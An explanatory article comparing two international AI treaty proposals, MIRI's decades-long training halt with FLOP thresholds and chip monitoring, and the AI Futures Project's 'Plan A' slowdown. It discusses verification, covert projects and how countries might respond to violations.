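Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. They propose a halt that could last decades, led by the United States and China and then extended to as many countries as possible. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt.

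The agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone can train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden.

These limits are very strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which a company must notify the European Union, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's rule on internal use. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement exempts safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

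Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the ban. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule without owning an illegal number of chips, but to train anything forbidden it would need either years or a larger cluster that is easier to notice.

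Governments would have to find existing chips and track new ones. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because engineers have not yet developed tamper-resistant devices that can show what a chip is doing.

The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make its compute limits ineffective. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling by the same two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be trained below the banned level in a little over four years. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to put into law in the United States, because courts there are very reluctant to let the government forbid publication in advance.

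Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that progress in AI would make it less effective. They also say the political will does not exist yet, so they propose having a plan ready and working towards it in stages. This is sensible because negotiators in a crisis will use whatever draft is available, but each year of waiting leaves them with more chips to find and better algorithms to contain.

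### A treaty to slow down

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends a less severe deal that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development would continue, but countries would declare their computing capacity and open it to inspection. The plan would also make research ideas public so that outsiders could judge the risks for themselves.

The two plans differ most over how to use the time gained. According to one commenter on the launch post, Plan A assumes the treaty will eventually fall apart, so it aims to slow AI only as much as needed for alignment research to get ahead. On that view, a longer halt has little value if safety researchers can't use it well. They may need advanced models to study, as in the variant of Gan's model in which people learn too little from a pause that comes too early.

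Others want much more time. One person who worked on the scenario would rather seek a delay of more than 25 years, or else restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which he thought could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Another commenter suggested using the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. One of the plan's authors replied that raising intelligence worldwide was almost impossible within 30 years. The authors treat a long halt as a serious option, and said it might even be better than Plan A.

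The reader who wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other also criticized the plan's openness, arguing that almost every advance in AI has depended on people giving knowledge away. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and companies' claims of safety. Secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods, but it also means outsiders take longer to detect dangerous development.

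### When a deal breaks down

A deal that caps how chips are used leaves the chips in place. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has pointed out that a country could redirect them immediately if the deal collapsed. This problem is particularly large under Plan A, which relies on adding more compute. A government that seized 1% of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks.

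The other countries would probably notice, because inspectors would report that someone had locked them out. But they would have only days or weeks to respond, and the easiest response would be to redirect their own chips too. The race would then resume with far more hardware than when the countries agreed to stop it. MIRI's plan has a similar weakness, since monitored data centres would still be running existing models, but countries that had restricted chip production would have fewer chips to redirect.

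The large amount of declared compute in Plan A also keeps a covert project far behind. Cutting the total would therefore give more protection against a country that leaves openly, but less against one that cheats secretly. Dismantling chips would help against open withdrawal, because a country would have to replace them before it could race. But it would also give up everything useful the chips could have done, and a country that suspected its rival of hiding chips would be foolish to dismantle its own first.

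Both plans depend on verification that mostly doesn't exist, and much of the work needed to develop it has not begun. Better verification would make a treaty safer to sign, but governments would still have to want one.

They would also have to decide what to do about a violation. Papers on detecting secret AI projects often don't say how a hidden data centre would be closed once it was found. Scher and colleagues go further than most. In their plan, countries begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and can escalate to other means of disrupting a project, which are deliberately left broad. A dispute between nuclear powers would be most dangerous at that stage. A country that thinks a rival's project could threaten its survival may consider sabotage or a military strike, and may have to decide on weak evidence, such as a few missing chips and one informant's account.

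Countries could agree on some of these responses before anyone is accused, so that they would not have to negotiate them during a crisis. For example, a treaty might bar a member that refuses an inspection for 30 days from receiving new AI chips until it lets the inspectors in. This penalty would be hard to escape because so few companies can make the chips, but it would not affect chips the country already had.
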